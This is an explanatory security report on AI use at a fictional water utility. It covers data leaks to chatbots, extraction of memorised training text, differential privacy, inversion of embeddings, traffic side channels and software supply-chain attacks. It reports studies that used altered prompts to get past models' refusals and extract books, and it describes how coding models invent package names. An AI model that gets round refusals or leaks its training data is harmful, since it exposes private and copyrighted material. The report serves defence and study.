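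None of this helps when staff use a chatbot the organisation doesn't control. A prominent case involves CISA, which co-wrote the guidance on AI in operational technology. Politico reported on 27 January 2026 that CISA's acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, had uploaded sensitive contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT in summer 2025. TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT* summarises the report, which relied on four officials at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CISA's parent department. They said the uploads set off automated alerts and led to a review of whether he had exposed government information. IBTimes UK's *Cyber Chief Madhu Gottumukkala Caught in ChatGPT Scandal* adds that the documents were marked "For Official Use Only".

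CISA normally blocks ChatGPT. In a statement reported by Cassandre Coyer of Bloomberg Government, the agency said that Gottumukkala had used it under a temporary exception, most recently in mid-July 2025. That date conflicts with the officials' timeline. The statement is only CISA's version of events, though IBTimes UK treats it as disproving the officials' account. Senator Chuck Grassley (2026) wrote to Gottumukkala about the reports on 5 February.

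An upload of this kind discloses a document to the provider, and the sender can rarely find out whether anyone else reads it. The alerts notified DHS of the incident but did not retrieve the documents. The episode also shows why a ban alone tends to have gaps. People who find a tool useful ask for exceptions, and here the head of the agency had one. An approved assistant with known retention terms gives staff less reason to ask for exceptions.

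### What a model remembers

The utility's assistant looks documents up when it needs them, so its model holds no operational data after the conversation ends. But if the utility fine-tunes the model (trains it further on the utility's own tickets), or if a provider trains on stored prompts, some of that text may become part of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Deleting the original ticket does not remove the text from the weights, and the model has no access list for what it has learned.

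*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines memorisation as being able to recover from a model whether a particular item was in its training data. Extraction is the stronger case, in which someone gets the model to reproduce the item word for word or nearly so. In a membership inference attack, the attacker already has a candidate text and tries to work out whether the model trained on it, typically by measuring how predictable the text is to the model compared with similar texts it has never seen. An intruder who suspects that a station still uses a certain controller could test sentences from imagined maintenance tickets this way. The result would be a probability, and it would be unreliable if the wording were common in the trade.

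The usual extraction test takes 100 tokens of known training text, gives the model the first 50, and counts a success if the model continues with exactly the other 50. Early attackers extracted hundreds of verbatim training sequences from language models, including rare and sensitive ones, using only queries and without knowing the text beforehand, according to *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026). In 2023, researchers extracted training data from ChatGPT with simple repetitive prompts.

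Makers of commercial models have since added safeguards, and Ahmed and colleagues tested four such models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening of a book and asked it to continue word for word. If the reply matched at least 60% of the next stretch in one unbroken run, they kept asking for more. They then measured how much of the book appeared in long, nearly verbatim passages. The results for the first Harry Potter book were as follows.

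| Model | Altered prompts needed to get past refusals | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each model and warn against reading the figures as a ranking. They also chose books that an earlier study had found heavily memorised, and most of their experiments on eleven copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. All four models are now old. The results still show that a commercial model can store almost all of a long text and that a refusal to recite it is weak protection.

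Results for famous novels are a poor guide to how well a model would remember a maintenance ticket. The internet contains many copies of a famous novel and long quotations from it, whereas a ticket may appear in the training data only once. An attacker may also lack the opening words that make extraction easy. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* cites an argument that some published estimates are too high because the prompts contained hints of the answer. However, fine-tuning makes memorization more likely, because a company often trains the model on a small collection several times, and a password pasted into 50 tickets is repeated in each pass.

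### Limiting what one record can teach a model

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any single record can affect a trained model. A training procedure *M* satisfies it if, for every pair of datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one record and every set *S* of possible results,

P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e^ε · P(*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*) + δ.

*D* might be the utility's tickets and *D′* the same tickets with one blanked out. Training involves random choices, so *M* can produce different models from the same data, and P is the probability over those choices. *S* can be any outcome an attacker might want, such as a model that completes "the gate code is" with the real code. The number ε (epsilon) limits how much more likely the record can make that outcome, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy. The number δ (delta) is a small extra allowance for failure. The inequality must also hold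 with *D* and *D′* swapped.

The common way to achieve this is to change how the model learns. At each step, ordinary training calculates how each example would adjust the model's weights and applies the average. The private version first limits the size of each example's adjustment, then adds random noise to the total. As a result, no single example can change the weights much, and the noise hides most of the change it does make.

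*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google model with one billion parameters (adjustable weights) that was trained with differential privacy from the start, with ε at most 2 and δ at most 1.1 × 10^−10. A model that had never seen a particular six-digit gate code would guess it once in a million tries. Under this guarantee, a model trained on the code could produce it at most about 7.4 times in a million, because e^2 ≈ 7.4. The limit on membership inference is looser. An attacker who is 50% sure that a record was in the training data could, in the worst case, become 88% sure, because e^2/(1 + e^2) ≈ 0.88.

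The guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens, but Google's training mixture could include the same document up to seven times. With seven copies, the exponents add up and the factor rises from e^2, about 7.4, to e^14, about 1.2 million, which gives a six-digit code no protection. An organisation that wants to rely on differential privacy therefore has to remove duplicates first or define a record more broadly, such as everything about one site.

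Sinha and colleagues also ran the 50-token extraction test on about a million training samples. They found no memorisation, even when they counted continuations that were 90% right, but found some in every earlier Gemma model trained without differential privacy.

Private training made VaultGemma considerably less capable. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it scored 11.2, while the ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size scored 39.8. On a set of easy school science questions, the scores were 51.8 and 71.3. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, scored 6.0 on TriviaQA and 51.1 on the science questions. The gap to Gemma 3 is partly due to other causes, since VaultGemma used the older Gemma 2 training recipe, but its developers still estimate that private training is about five years behind ordinary training.

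A utility is more likely to fine-tune an existing model than to train one from scratch. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a six-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles and had it write articles on topics from that collection. They then used a second model to check each claim against the original. The middle column below is calculated from the definition of differential privacy, ignoring δ, for a gate code that appears in one record.

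| Training | Highest chance of producing the code, if guessing succeeds once in a million | Correct claims, AI topics | Correct claims, science topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, no privacy | No limit | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Fine-tuned, ε = 16 | No limit (e^16 is about 8.9 million) | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuned, ε = 8 | 0.3% | 31.6% | 53.5% |
| Not fine-tuned | Code never seen | 32.9% | 52.1% |

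On AI topics, which the original model could hardly have known about, fine-tuning with ε = 8 did not improve the model. The looser setting, ε = 16, kept a little of the benefit of ordinary fine-tuning, although the shortfall on these topics was not statistically significant. The formal guarantee at ε = 16 offers no meaningful protection for a secret as short as a gate code. Real attacks may be far less successful than the formula permits, so ε = 16 could still help in practice, but the utility would have to test this.

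Ramesh and colleagues found that private models produced false facts in place of rare ones, which they had expected the models to leave out. The added noise spreads the model's probability over more candidate words, some of them wrong. Maintenance records consist largely of rare facts, such as which valve feeds which tank, so a privately fine-tuned model is likely to get wrong the details that technicians ask about. Keeping such facts in documents that the assistant retrieves avoids the problem, provided the document permissions are set correctly.

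### Rebuilding text from a search index

The retrieval index represents passages as lists of numbers called embeddings. Although these look meaningless to a person, an attacker who steals the index can partly turn them back into text because they capture the meaning of the passages. *When Shuffling Fails* (2026) cites a 2023 attack designed to recover whole sentences from embeddings.

For such an embedding inversion, the attacker first runs many ordinary sentences through the same embedding model the victim uses. The attacker then trains a second model on the pairs of sentences and number lists, so that it can reconstruct a sentence from its numbers, and gives it the stolen lists. The attacker can check a guess by converting it back into numbers and comparing them with the stolen list, then adjust the wording and try again. A reconstructed passage may get a pump's serial number wrong but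 still reveal that the north station's controller runs outdated software.

In many installations a thief doesn't need to invert the embeddings. The gateway has to send the model readable passages, so the index often stores the text beside them. Inversion matters most when a company keeps the text on its own machines and gives only the embeddings to an outside search service, believing they are anonymous. Embeddings need the same access rules as the documents they came from, and when the utility deletes a document, it has to delete the embeddings too.

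### What encrypted traffic gives away

When the technician's question goes to an outside provider, encryption hides the words from anyone watching the connection, but not the amount of data or its timing. The usual encryption methods add a fixed number of bytes to each message, so the size of the encrypted message reveals the size of the original. Chatbots tend to stream their answers, sending them in small pieces as the model produces them. An observer, such as an internet provider or someone on the same Wi-Fi network, therefore sees a long series of sizes and intervals that depends on the answer.

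In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether this series reveals the topic. The two Microsoft researchers had a language model write 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, and sent each one 100 times to 28 commercial models. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, recorded the encrypted traffic, and trained programs to pick out the money laundering conversations. They kept 20 of the 100 versions out of training and used them for the final test, to check that the programs could recognise new wordings.

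McDonald and Bar Or gave each model a score, where 100% means the program ranked every money laundering conversation above all the others. They write that 17 of the 28 models scored over 98%, but their table shows 12 over 98% and 17 over 97%. Google's and Amazon's models leaked less, with scores between 71% and 84%.

A spy would face far more unrelated conversations than this. McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to one target conversation among 10,000 others, and reported that for 17 models an observer could catch 5 to 20% of the targets with no false alarms. Their data can't support so firm a claim. Zero false alarms in at most 11,716 unrelated conversations is compatible with a true rate as high as about 0.026%, by the same calculation as for failed probes. At that rate, 10,000 unrelated conversations would produce two or three false alarms, and if an observer caught one target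 in five, only about 7% of the alarms would be correct. The real figure could be anywhere between 7% and 100%. Microsoft (2025) acknowledges that the precision figures are projections limited by the amount of data.

McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI had fixes in place in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft's Azure service in October, while some other companies declined or did not reply. OpenAI and Microsoft now add a random length of meaningless text to each piece of a streamed answer, and Mistral does something similar. The researchers measured three remedies:

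| Remedy | Model tested | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | GPT-4o mini on Azure | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Sending five tokens at a time | GPT-4o mini from OpenAI | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Inserting false packets | GPT-4o mini from OpenAI | 98.1% | 93.3% |

Microsoft considers the attack on Azure no longer practical, despite a score of 92.9%. An attack with a score that high can still produce mostly false alarms. In projections from the main test, an observer targeting an unprotected model with a score of 93.4% could catch one target in ten only if about 98% of the alarms were false. Sending tokens in groups also protected most other models much better than it protected GPT-4o mini, and McDonald and Bar Or could not explain the difference.

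Later papers disagree on how well the fixes work. According to *SkillWatermark* (2026), padding and grouping have defeated an older attack that rebuilt answers from the length of each token. But *NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined seven common ways of deploying a chatbot and found full defences in only one. It reports recovering about 70% of the information in medical and legal conversations. The attacker uses the same application as the victim, collects sample conversations with their network traffic, and has a language model write a conversation that fits the victim's traffic pattern. The 70% figure measures similarity to the original, so a recovered conversation can resemble it without containing the same facts. The method works better on applications that cover a narrow range of subjects, such as a water utility's assistant.

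An organisation that runs its own model doesn't get the providers' fixes. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded 60,000 conversations with ten freely available models on their own server. A program that was given the model's identity used only the answers' network traffic to identify which of six kinds of task the user had set, such as summarising or writing code. It was right in 67.4% of cases (the abstract gives 76.7%), compared with 16.7% for guessing. A real observer would do worse, because the program only had to choose among six known categories and the recordings contained none of the disturbance of a busy network.

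For the utility, this is a smaller risk than a badly shared folder. An intruder on the office network can steal the diagrams themselves and has little reason to time packets, while an outside observer sees all the staff's questions mixed together in the gateway's traffic. Microsoft advises worried users to choose services that don't stream, and the utility can easily set its gateway to request each answer in one piece. The technician then waits a few seconds longer for the first word, and an observer learns little more than the length of the answer and how long the model took to write it.

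## How malicious code enters software packages

The utility's gateway can enforce every document permission and still leak everything it handles if one of its packages contains a backdoor. Its programmers may have chosen only 20 packages, but those depend on others, and a program like this can easily end up with 300 dependencies. Nobody at the utility has heard of most of their authors. The utility's software supply chain consists of the people, code, build machines and registries through which this software reaches it.

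### From author to installation

An author writes code on their own computer and sends it to a source repository, a shared store that records each change and the account that made it. Many projects keep their repository on GitHub. A build pipeline then starts a temporary machine, fetches the source, runs tests, compiles the code if necessary and packs the result into an archive called a package. The pipeline, or sometimes the author by hand, uploads the package to a registry. Python's public registry is PyPI, and JavaScript's is npm, which GitHub runs. An installer on the utility's machine then downloads the package and its dependencies and unpacks them.

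A backdoor can enter at any of these steps, and checking an earlier step won't reveal it.

| Step | How a backdoor can get in | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Author | A trusted maintainer adds it | XZ Utils, 2024 |
| Source repository | An intruder adds code through a stolen account | keyv, August 2026 |
| Build pipeline | Someone alters the build instructions or the compiler | Red Hat's npm packages, June 2026; Thompson's compiler, 1984 |
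| Registry | An intruder uploads a version with stolen publishing rights, or registers a name that people request by mistake | agent-framework, November 2026; names invented by coding models |
| Installation | The package runs code on arrival and steals the keys to further packages | Tensorlake, October 2026 |

Model files travel by a similar route and can carry backdoors of their own.

### Code that runs before anyone uses the package

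A malicious package can cause damage during installation, before the program that needs it starts. An npm package may include install scripts, commands that the installer runs while setting up the package. These scripts have legitimate uses, such as compiling a component for the local processor. Installing a Python package from source also runs the package's own build code.

The installer only unpacks a ready-built Python package, but the package can contain a start-up file with a name ending in .pth. Whenever Python starts, it reads the .pth files in its package folder and runs any import lines in them. IT-Administrator's *Microsoft-Paket auf PyPI stiehlt Zugangsdaten*, a German report on the agent-framework attack, describes a 23-byte start-up file. Its single line launched a program that stole credentials, even if the user never opened the Microsoft software in the package.

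Malicious code in a package can usually read saved logins for several services when it runs on a developer's laptop. A build machine may hold the keys for publishing the company's own software.

In June 2026 GitHub announced that version 12 of npm's installer would turn install scripts off by default and let users approve the ones they need. GitHub warned in *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available* (2026) that even with install scripts off, a dependency fetched straight from a Git repository could still run code during installation by changing which program npm used for fetching. Version 12 also blocks such dependencies by default.

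Malware can also run when the user starts the program rather than during installation. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*, a malicious version of the npm package dforge-mcp ran its hidden code only when someone launched the package. Blocking install scripts would not have stopped the attack.

### XZ Utils and the trusted maintainer

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools present on most Linux systems. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began to send useful improvements to Lasse Collin, who maintained the project in his spare time. Other accounts, possibly run by the same people, complained that Collin was too slow and pressed him to share the work. By 2023 Jia Tan was publishing the releases. Versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, from February and March 2024, contained a backdoor, now listed as CVE-2024-3094.

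The public repository held only part of the malicious code. Jia Tan had added two compressed files that passed for test samples, the damaged or unusual inputs that programmers use to check a compression tool. Such files look like random bytes, so reviewers had little reason to question them. The script that extracted the hidden code and built it into the library was only in the release archive, the bundle of files that Linux distributors download to make their packages.

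XZ's release archive normally differed from its repository, because older projects generate some of their build scripts automatically and add them to the archive to save users a step. Distributors who built XZ from the archive for certain common Linux systems got the backdoor, which was absent from libraries built from the repository.

The backdoor targeted SSH, the service administrators use to log in to servers remotely. SSH doesn't need XZ, but several distributions had modified it to load a system library that does. The backdoor let anyone with one particular secret key run commands on an affected server without an account.

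Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, discovered the backdoor in XZ while measuring performance. SSH logins on his test machine used too much processor time and took about half a second longer than before. He also remembered odd memory errors involving XZ's library. He traced both problems to the release archive and published his findings on the oss-security mailing list on 29 March 2024. The backdoored versions had reached test editions of Debian and Fedora, but not the stable editions that most servers run.

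No reviewer found the backdoor in the five weeks after version 5.6.0 was released. If it had not slowed logins, it might well have reached the stable editions.

### Publishing rights to a Microsoft package

An intruder who can publish under a known name can distribute malicious code without years of preparation. Agent Framework is Microsoft's toolkit for building AI agents, and developers install it from PyPI as agent-framework. On 17 November 2026 someone uploaded version 1.26.1, which contained a start-up file and a program that steals credentials.

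Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* reports that the package still loaded Microsoft's genuine core code, so the toolkit worked as usual. The stealer copied credential files and any settings whose names suggested a secret. It also read the settings of up to 300 other running programs, so a key the utility had given to another program on the same machine could also have leaked.

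PyPI quarantined the release after 31 minutes, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*. The quarantine stopped the release's distribution but left the intruder's publishing rights intact. Two minutes later, the intruder uploaded version 1.26.2, which had a renamed start-up file and also tried to obtain tokens (temporary digital passes) from GitHub's build service. PyPI removed this version after about eight minutes. It later quarantined the publisher too, IT-Administrator reports.

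TechRadar estimates about 150 downloads, based on the package's average of 287 an hour. That matches the first version's 31 minutes online; including the second version's eight minutes raises the estimate to about 187. Neither figure shows how many victims there were, because build machines and copies of the registry download packages automatically, often many times.

Infobae's *Una herramienta de Microsoft escondía malware capaz de robar claves de GitHub* (2026) reports that Microsoft told The Register it had made some repositories private while it investigated. At the end of November, Microsoft still could not say when the toolkit's repository would reopen, according to ETN's Finnish report *Microsoftin Python-paketista tehtiin Troijan hevonen*. None of the analyses Help Net Security read explains how the intruder gained publishing rights.

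Returning to the clean version does not undo the theft, so an affected organisation has to rebuild the machine and replace every credential the stealer could have read. Even that may not be enough, because the stealer also requested new tokens from cloud services. The security company StepSecurity found no confirmation that any service issued one, but a token issued before the organisation changed its passwords could still work afterwards.

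### Shai-Hulud and the theft of publishing tokens

The Shai-Hulud worms are self-spreading malware that moves through npm by stealing the tokens used to publish packages there. When a machine installs an infected package, an install script searches the machine for these tokens. The worm looks up which other packages each token can update, adds itself to them and publishes the results as new versions. The process repeats on machines that install those versions.

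The first wave of the Shai-Hulud npm worm, in September 2025, hit more than 180 packages, according to SecurityWeek. GitHub responded that month with stricter login rules and narrower tokens, set out in *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain*, but the worms continued to spread. On 4 August 2026 an intruder took over the GitHub account behind keyv, a storage library with about 127 million downloads a week, and within hours the worm was in more than 1,280 packages, according to *Inside the fourth wave of the Shai-Hulud npm worm*, an opinion column in SC Media. The column attributes the speed to build machines, which install hundreds of packages a day without anyone watching and often hold publishing tokens.

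Two months later the malware appeared in software for Tensorlake, a service that provides isolated environments in which companies can run AI agents and the code they write. Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) reports that on 8 October 2026 researchers found a malicious release of the package developers install to use the service. Tensorlake's isolation worked as intended but didn't protect developers, because the malware ran on their own machines during installation.

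Researchers detected the release about 11 minutes after it appeared. At the package's usual rate of 12,000 downloads a week, it would have been downloaded about 13 times by then. The malware tried to use any publishing tokens it found to infect more packages, so even a few downloads could have started a new wave of infections.

The malware also monitored the GitHub tokens it had stolen, and could wipe the owner's home folder if the owner revoked one under certain conditions. Mishcon de Reya therefore advises victims to isolate the machine and remove the malware before revoking their credentials, which victims of a theft would normally do at once.

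### Package names that coding models invent

Language models that write code sometimes name a package that does not exist. An attacker can publish a malicious package under that name, which people may then install on the model's advice. This practice is called slopsquatting, a term coined by Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation.

Spracklen and colleagues (2025) measured how often AI models invent package names in *We Have a Package for You!*. They had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of Python and JavaScript code, then checked the roughly 2.2 million package names in it against lists of real packages. About a fifth of the names were invented. The average rate was at least 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for freely available ones.

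An invented name is useful to an attacker only if the model produces it again. The researchers took 500 prompts that had led to an invented name and ran each ten more times. The same name came back every time for 43% of the prompts and never for 39%. An attacker could therefore find promising names by asking a model ordinary programming questions and noting which invented names recur.

All the models in the study appeared before 2025, so its rates may be too high for current ones. But even a low rate can matter because so many people use these models. Bar Lanyado of Lasso Security found that models kept recommending a Python package called huggingface-cli, which did not exist. Lanyado registered an empty package under that name, and it received more than 30,000 downloads in three months.

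A programmer may notice a strange package name before installing it, but AI agents often install packages without asking anyone. The security company Bloom estimates that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical work computer and nearly 350 on a developer's, according to Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026). Checking that a package exists doesn't protect the agent, because the attacker has already published one under that name. The utility could instead limit its agents to packages that a person has approved.

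### A compiler that hides its own backdoor

A compiler translates source code into the instructions a processor runs. If the compiler adds a backdoor, reading all of a package's source code would not reveal it. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described how to hide a backdoor this way in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984).

Thompson first changed a compiler's source so that it added a secret password to the Unix login program when compiling it. The login program's source stayed clean, but anyone who read the compiler's source would have seen the change. He therefore added a second change, which made the compiler insert both changes into the new compiler whenever it compiled its own source.

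He compiled this version once and then restored the original, clean source. From then on, anyone who compiled the clean source with the tampered compiler got another tampered compiler. Someone could read the source of both the compiler and the login program without finding any malicious code.

David A. Wheeler developed a test for this attack called diverse double-compiling. Suppose the utility suspects compiler A. It compiles A's clean source with an unrelated compiler B, then uses the result to compile A's source again. If A has not been tampered with and the process introduces no random differences, the final program should match A byte for byte. A mismatch needs investigation but may have a harmless cause. A match shows that A corresponds to its source, unless B contains the same trick.

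Thompson's attack is hard to keep working as a compiler changes, and simpler methods have been enough for the intruders of 2026. For a utility, build tools need as much protection as source code, because an intruder who alters a build script gets much the same result with less effort.

### The odds across 300 packages

The number of dependencies matters even if each one is very safe. If each of *n* packages has a probability *p* of being tampered with in a year, independently of the others, the probability that this happens to at least one is

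1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With invented values of *p* = 0.0001, or one in 10,000, and *n* = 300, the risk is 1 − 0.9999^300 ≈ 0.03, or about 3% a year. For the 20 packages that the utility's programmers chose by name, it would be only 0.2%. Over ten years, the risk for all 300 rises to about 26%. Nobody knows the true value of *p*, so the formula is useful mainly for seeing how the risk grows with the number of packages.

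The risks to the packages are not independent if the packages share maintainers. Suppose 30 people each maintain ten of the 300 packages, and an intruder can tamper with a package only by stealing its maintainer's account, which again has a probability of 0.0001 a year. The chance of any tampering falls to 0.3% a year, but a single theft now exposes ten packages, so the average number of tampered packages is still 0.03 a year.

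Shared tools have a similar effect, and they can also raise *p* itself. A tampered tool used in many build pipelines can expose the publishing keys of every project that uses it. The 2026 compromise of LiteLLM, a gateway for language models, apparently began this way, through the scanner Trivy. During a worm outbreak, each infected package makes the next infection more likely. An estimate of *p* based on several quiet years would badly understate the risk on a day like 4 August 2026.

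### Pinned versions and waiting periods

The utility can reduce these risks by controlling when it receives new versions. Pinning a version means setting the installer to accept only that version. A stricter form also records a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents, and the installer rejects any file whose hash differs. A matching hash proves that the file is the one the utility chose earlier, but that file may already have been harmful when the utility chose it.

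Lock files record pinned versions, so an installation of agent-framework pinned to version 1.26.0 would not have fetched 1.26.1. The pin would have failed only if someone had updated it during the roughly 39 minutes when a malicious version was available. IT-Administrator is therefore too pessimistic in writing that lock files would not have protected the package's users. ENTER.CO's *agent-framework, el paquete de Microsoft en PyPI que robó credenciales* recommends both pins and hashes.

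Pinned versions eventually need updates, and a waiting period makes it less likely that an update brings in malware. Since July 2026, GitHub's update tool, Dependabot, has waited until a release is three days old before proposing it. A three-day wait would have avoided the malicious agent-framework releases but not the XZ Utils backdoor, which went undiscovered for five weeks. Waiting gives other people time to find a problem but doesn't show that a package is safe. It can work even if every user waits, because security companies examine new releases as they appear.

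Dependabot skips its waiting period for updates that fix a known vulnerability and proposes them immediately. This is sensible because attackers start using some flaws within days, but a malicious release that also fixes a reported flaw, like the one in the utility's Monday-to-Friday example, could skip the waiting period too. A person should at least read the changes in an urgent update before it reaches a machine that holds important keys.

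### Reproducible builds and signatures

A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical package. Programmers have to remove sources of variation such as the date, which many build tools write into the file. Several people can then build the package on separate machines and compare hashes. Matching hashes show that the published package came from that source and nobody altered it on one of the build machines. The source may still contain a backdoor, and if all the builders use the same tampered compiler, their packages will match even though all of them have been tampered with.

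Rebuilding the library could have exposed the XZ backdoor only if the builders had started from the repository, because a rebuild from the release archive would have reproduced the backdoor.

A digital signature proves that someone with a particular key signed exactly these bytes. It lets users detect changes made after signing, but the key's owner, or anyone who steals the key, can sign malware. Jia Tan could sign the XZ releases because he was their legitimate publisher.

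InfoQ (2026) notes that many developers want npm to have authors sign their own packages, but that the idea has been rejected for a decade on the grounds that it would deter contributors. Author signing could have stopped the keyv attack if the maintainer had kept the signing key on a separate device, since control of the GitHub account would not have been enough. Staged publishing, which npm introduced in May 2026, offers a similar barrier by keeping a new version private until a maintainer approves it with a second login factor. A worm with only a build machine's token can't give this approval, but maintainers have to turn the feature on themselves.

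### Provenance records and the SLSA levels

A provenance record is a signed statement of the source and build process that produced a package. Users can check the signature and see which repository and source version the build service used. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), a framework from the Open Source Security Foundation, grades how far users can rely on such a record.

| SLSA build level | Requirement | Protection |
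|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 1 | The package has a provenance record | Helps to find mistakes, but is easy to forge |
| 2 | A hosted build service creates and signs the record | Reveals changes made after the build |
| 3 | The service also isolates builds from each other and keeps its signing key away from the project's build steps | Makes it hard for one build to tamper with another or forge a record |

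A record can help when an intruder bypasses the build pipeline. In May 2026 someone uploaded three malicious versions of another Microsoft package directly to PyPI. The package is used with the company's Durable Functions service. StepSecurity found no build or release in Microsoft's repository that matched the three versions. An installer that required a record from that repository would have rejected them, provided the genuine versions normally came with one.

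A provenance record does not expose malicious code that an intruder publishes through the proper pipeline. On 1 June 2026, more than 30 of Red Hat's npm packages appeared with a worm inside. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* explains that someone using a compromised account had added a false release procedure to short-lived branches, which are side copies of the source. The pipeline ran it and published the packages with valid SLSA provenance. The malicious versions of keyv and dforge-mcp also had valid records. CloudSEK, the security company that investigated dforge-mcp, concluded that provenance shows where software was built but not whether its source code can be trusted.

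A higher build level would not have changed this, because all the levels in the table concern the build. SLSA has separate levels for the source, and the highest requires two people to review each change. This requirement would have made it harder for someone with one stolen account to add malicious code, though a reviewer can still overlook a backdoor hidden in a test file.

### The flaw in npm's Trusted Publishing

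Trusted Publishing is meant to end the theft of long-lived publishing tokens. The maintainer tells the registry which repository and release procedure may publish a package. When the procedure runs, the build service gives it a signed statement of identity. The registry exchanges this statement for a short-lived token with a narrow purpose, as Larson explains in guidance for package registries. The maintainer no longer has to store a permanent token that a worm could steal.

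In October 2026 Help Net Security reported that Bloom had found a way around npm's check that new versions of a package come from a trusted repository. npm identified the repository by its name. If a maintainer renamed or deleted it, a stranger could often register the old name, add a release procedure with the right file name and publish new versions of the package. The signed statement npm received also contained permanent identity numbers for the repository and its owner, but npm did not check these numbers, which would have exposed the stranger.

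GitHub confirmed to Help Net Security that it had validated the report and released fixes. npm's documentation describes the same remedy. A maintainer must publish successfully within two days of setting up a new configuration, or the configuration expires. Publishing successfully ties the configuration to the repository's permanent identity.

The documentation describes only newly created configurations, and GitHub's statement doesn't make clear whether the company also tied older, already used ones to a permanent identity. Bloom's count of more than 1,500 exposed packages also lacks independent confirmation because the company has not published their names. Nobody knows whether an attacker used the flaw.

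GitHub (2026) had already described the general danger in an April 2026 notice, about six weeks before Bloom's report. A new owner of a recycled repository name could gain access to cloud services that still trusted the old owner. GitHub added permanent numbers to the identity that those services check, but npm continued to rely on the name.

A package published through this flaw would have had a valid provenance record that listed the stranger's repository. A user who checked only the signature would have accepted the package, but one who also compared the listed repository with the project's real one might have noticed the difference. The utility should therefore record the expected repository for each important package and have its installer reject the package if its provenance record lists a different one.

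The utility can also prepare for a malicious package that passes all these checks. Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder advises organisations to install packages from an internal collection of approved versions, delete build machines after each job and use credentials that expire within an hour. He also recommends blocking outgoing connections to unapproved addresses, which also helps against prompt injection. The agent-framework stealer sent everything it collected to one public web address, so this block would have stopped the data from leaving.

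## The Trivy and LiteLLM compromises of 2026

In March and October 2026, attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a program that many organisations place between their staff and language models. The March attack began with a compromise of Trivy, a vulnerability scanner that LiteLLM's developers used. Aqua Security, LiteLLM and PyPI have published enough detail to follow the attacks step by step and ask which check could have stopped them at each point.

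### What the two tools can reach

Trivy is a free vulnerability scanner from Aqua Security. It lists the components of a program and looks them up in catalogues of known flaws. Developers often run it inside a build pipeline to scan every new version before release. The machine running the pipeline may hold tokens for the source repository, cloud accounts and the package registry. Trivy can often read these tokens, even though it needs few of them. Scanners normally open many files, so a tampered copy attracts little attention.

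LiteLLM gives programs one way to send requests to more than 100 language-model services. An organisation can run it as a gateway that stores the keys to OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers, so that staff never handle them. The invented utility's gateway could be a copy of LiteLLM. An intruder who controls the gateway can run up bills on every provider account and read the questions and answers that pass through it. Kiran Raj of the security company Endor Labs, quoted in ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise*, believes the attackers deliberately chose tools that have access to valuable credentials.

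### From Trivy to LiteLLM, February to March 2026

The chain of compromises started with a mistake in Trivy's build settings on GitHub. Anyone can propose a change to an open-source project, and one of Trivy's automated procedures ran the proposed code with the project's privileges. In late February a bot exploited this and stole a powerful access token, according to GitGuardian's *Trivy's March Supply Chain Attack Shows Where Secret Exposure Hurts Most* (2026).

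The Trivy team disclosed the theft on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but Aqua Security acknowledges in *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) that some of the old ones continued to work. According to the catalogue text in Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026), the replacement took a few days, and someone with a token that still worked could have used it to read the new credentials. Revoking all the old credentials before issuing new ones would have prevented this, though the project could not have published anything in the meantime.

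At about 17:43 UTC on 19 March, the attacker used the remaining access to publish a malicious Trivy release, version 0.69.4, and to alter two GitHub actions, which are ready-made steps that a pipeline downloads and runs. Projects usually request an action by its tag, a label such as a version number that points to one commit (a recorded state of the source). A repository's owner can move a tag to a different commit. The attacker moved 76 of the 77 tags of Trivy's main action, and all seven tags of a smaller one, to malicious commits, so pipelines that had requested the same version for years began running the malicious code.

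To disguise the switch, the attacker copied the author, date and description of each original commit. The copies lacked the signature that GitHub had put on the originals, and a commit dated 2021 had a parent commit from March 2026. GitHub's website still showed an "Immutable" badge next to the altered tags. Aqua Security thinks the attacker may have locked the tags after moving them, in which case the badge only meant that the malicious version would stay in place.

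The malicious action collected passwords and tokens from the build machine, encrypted them and sent them to a misspelt version of Aqua Security's domain. Then it ran the real scan, so developers saw the results they expected.

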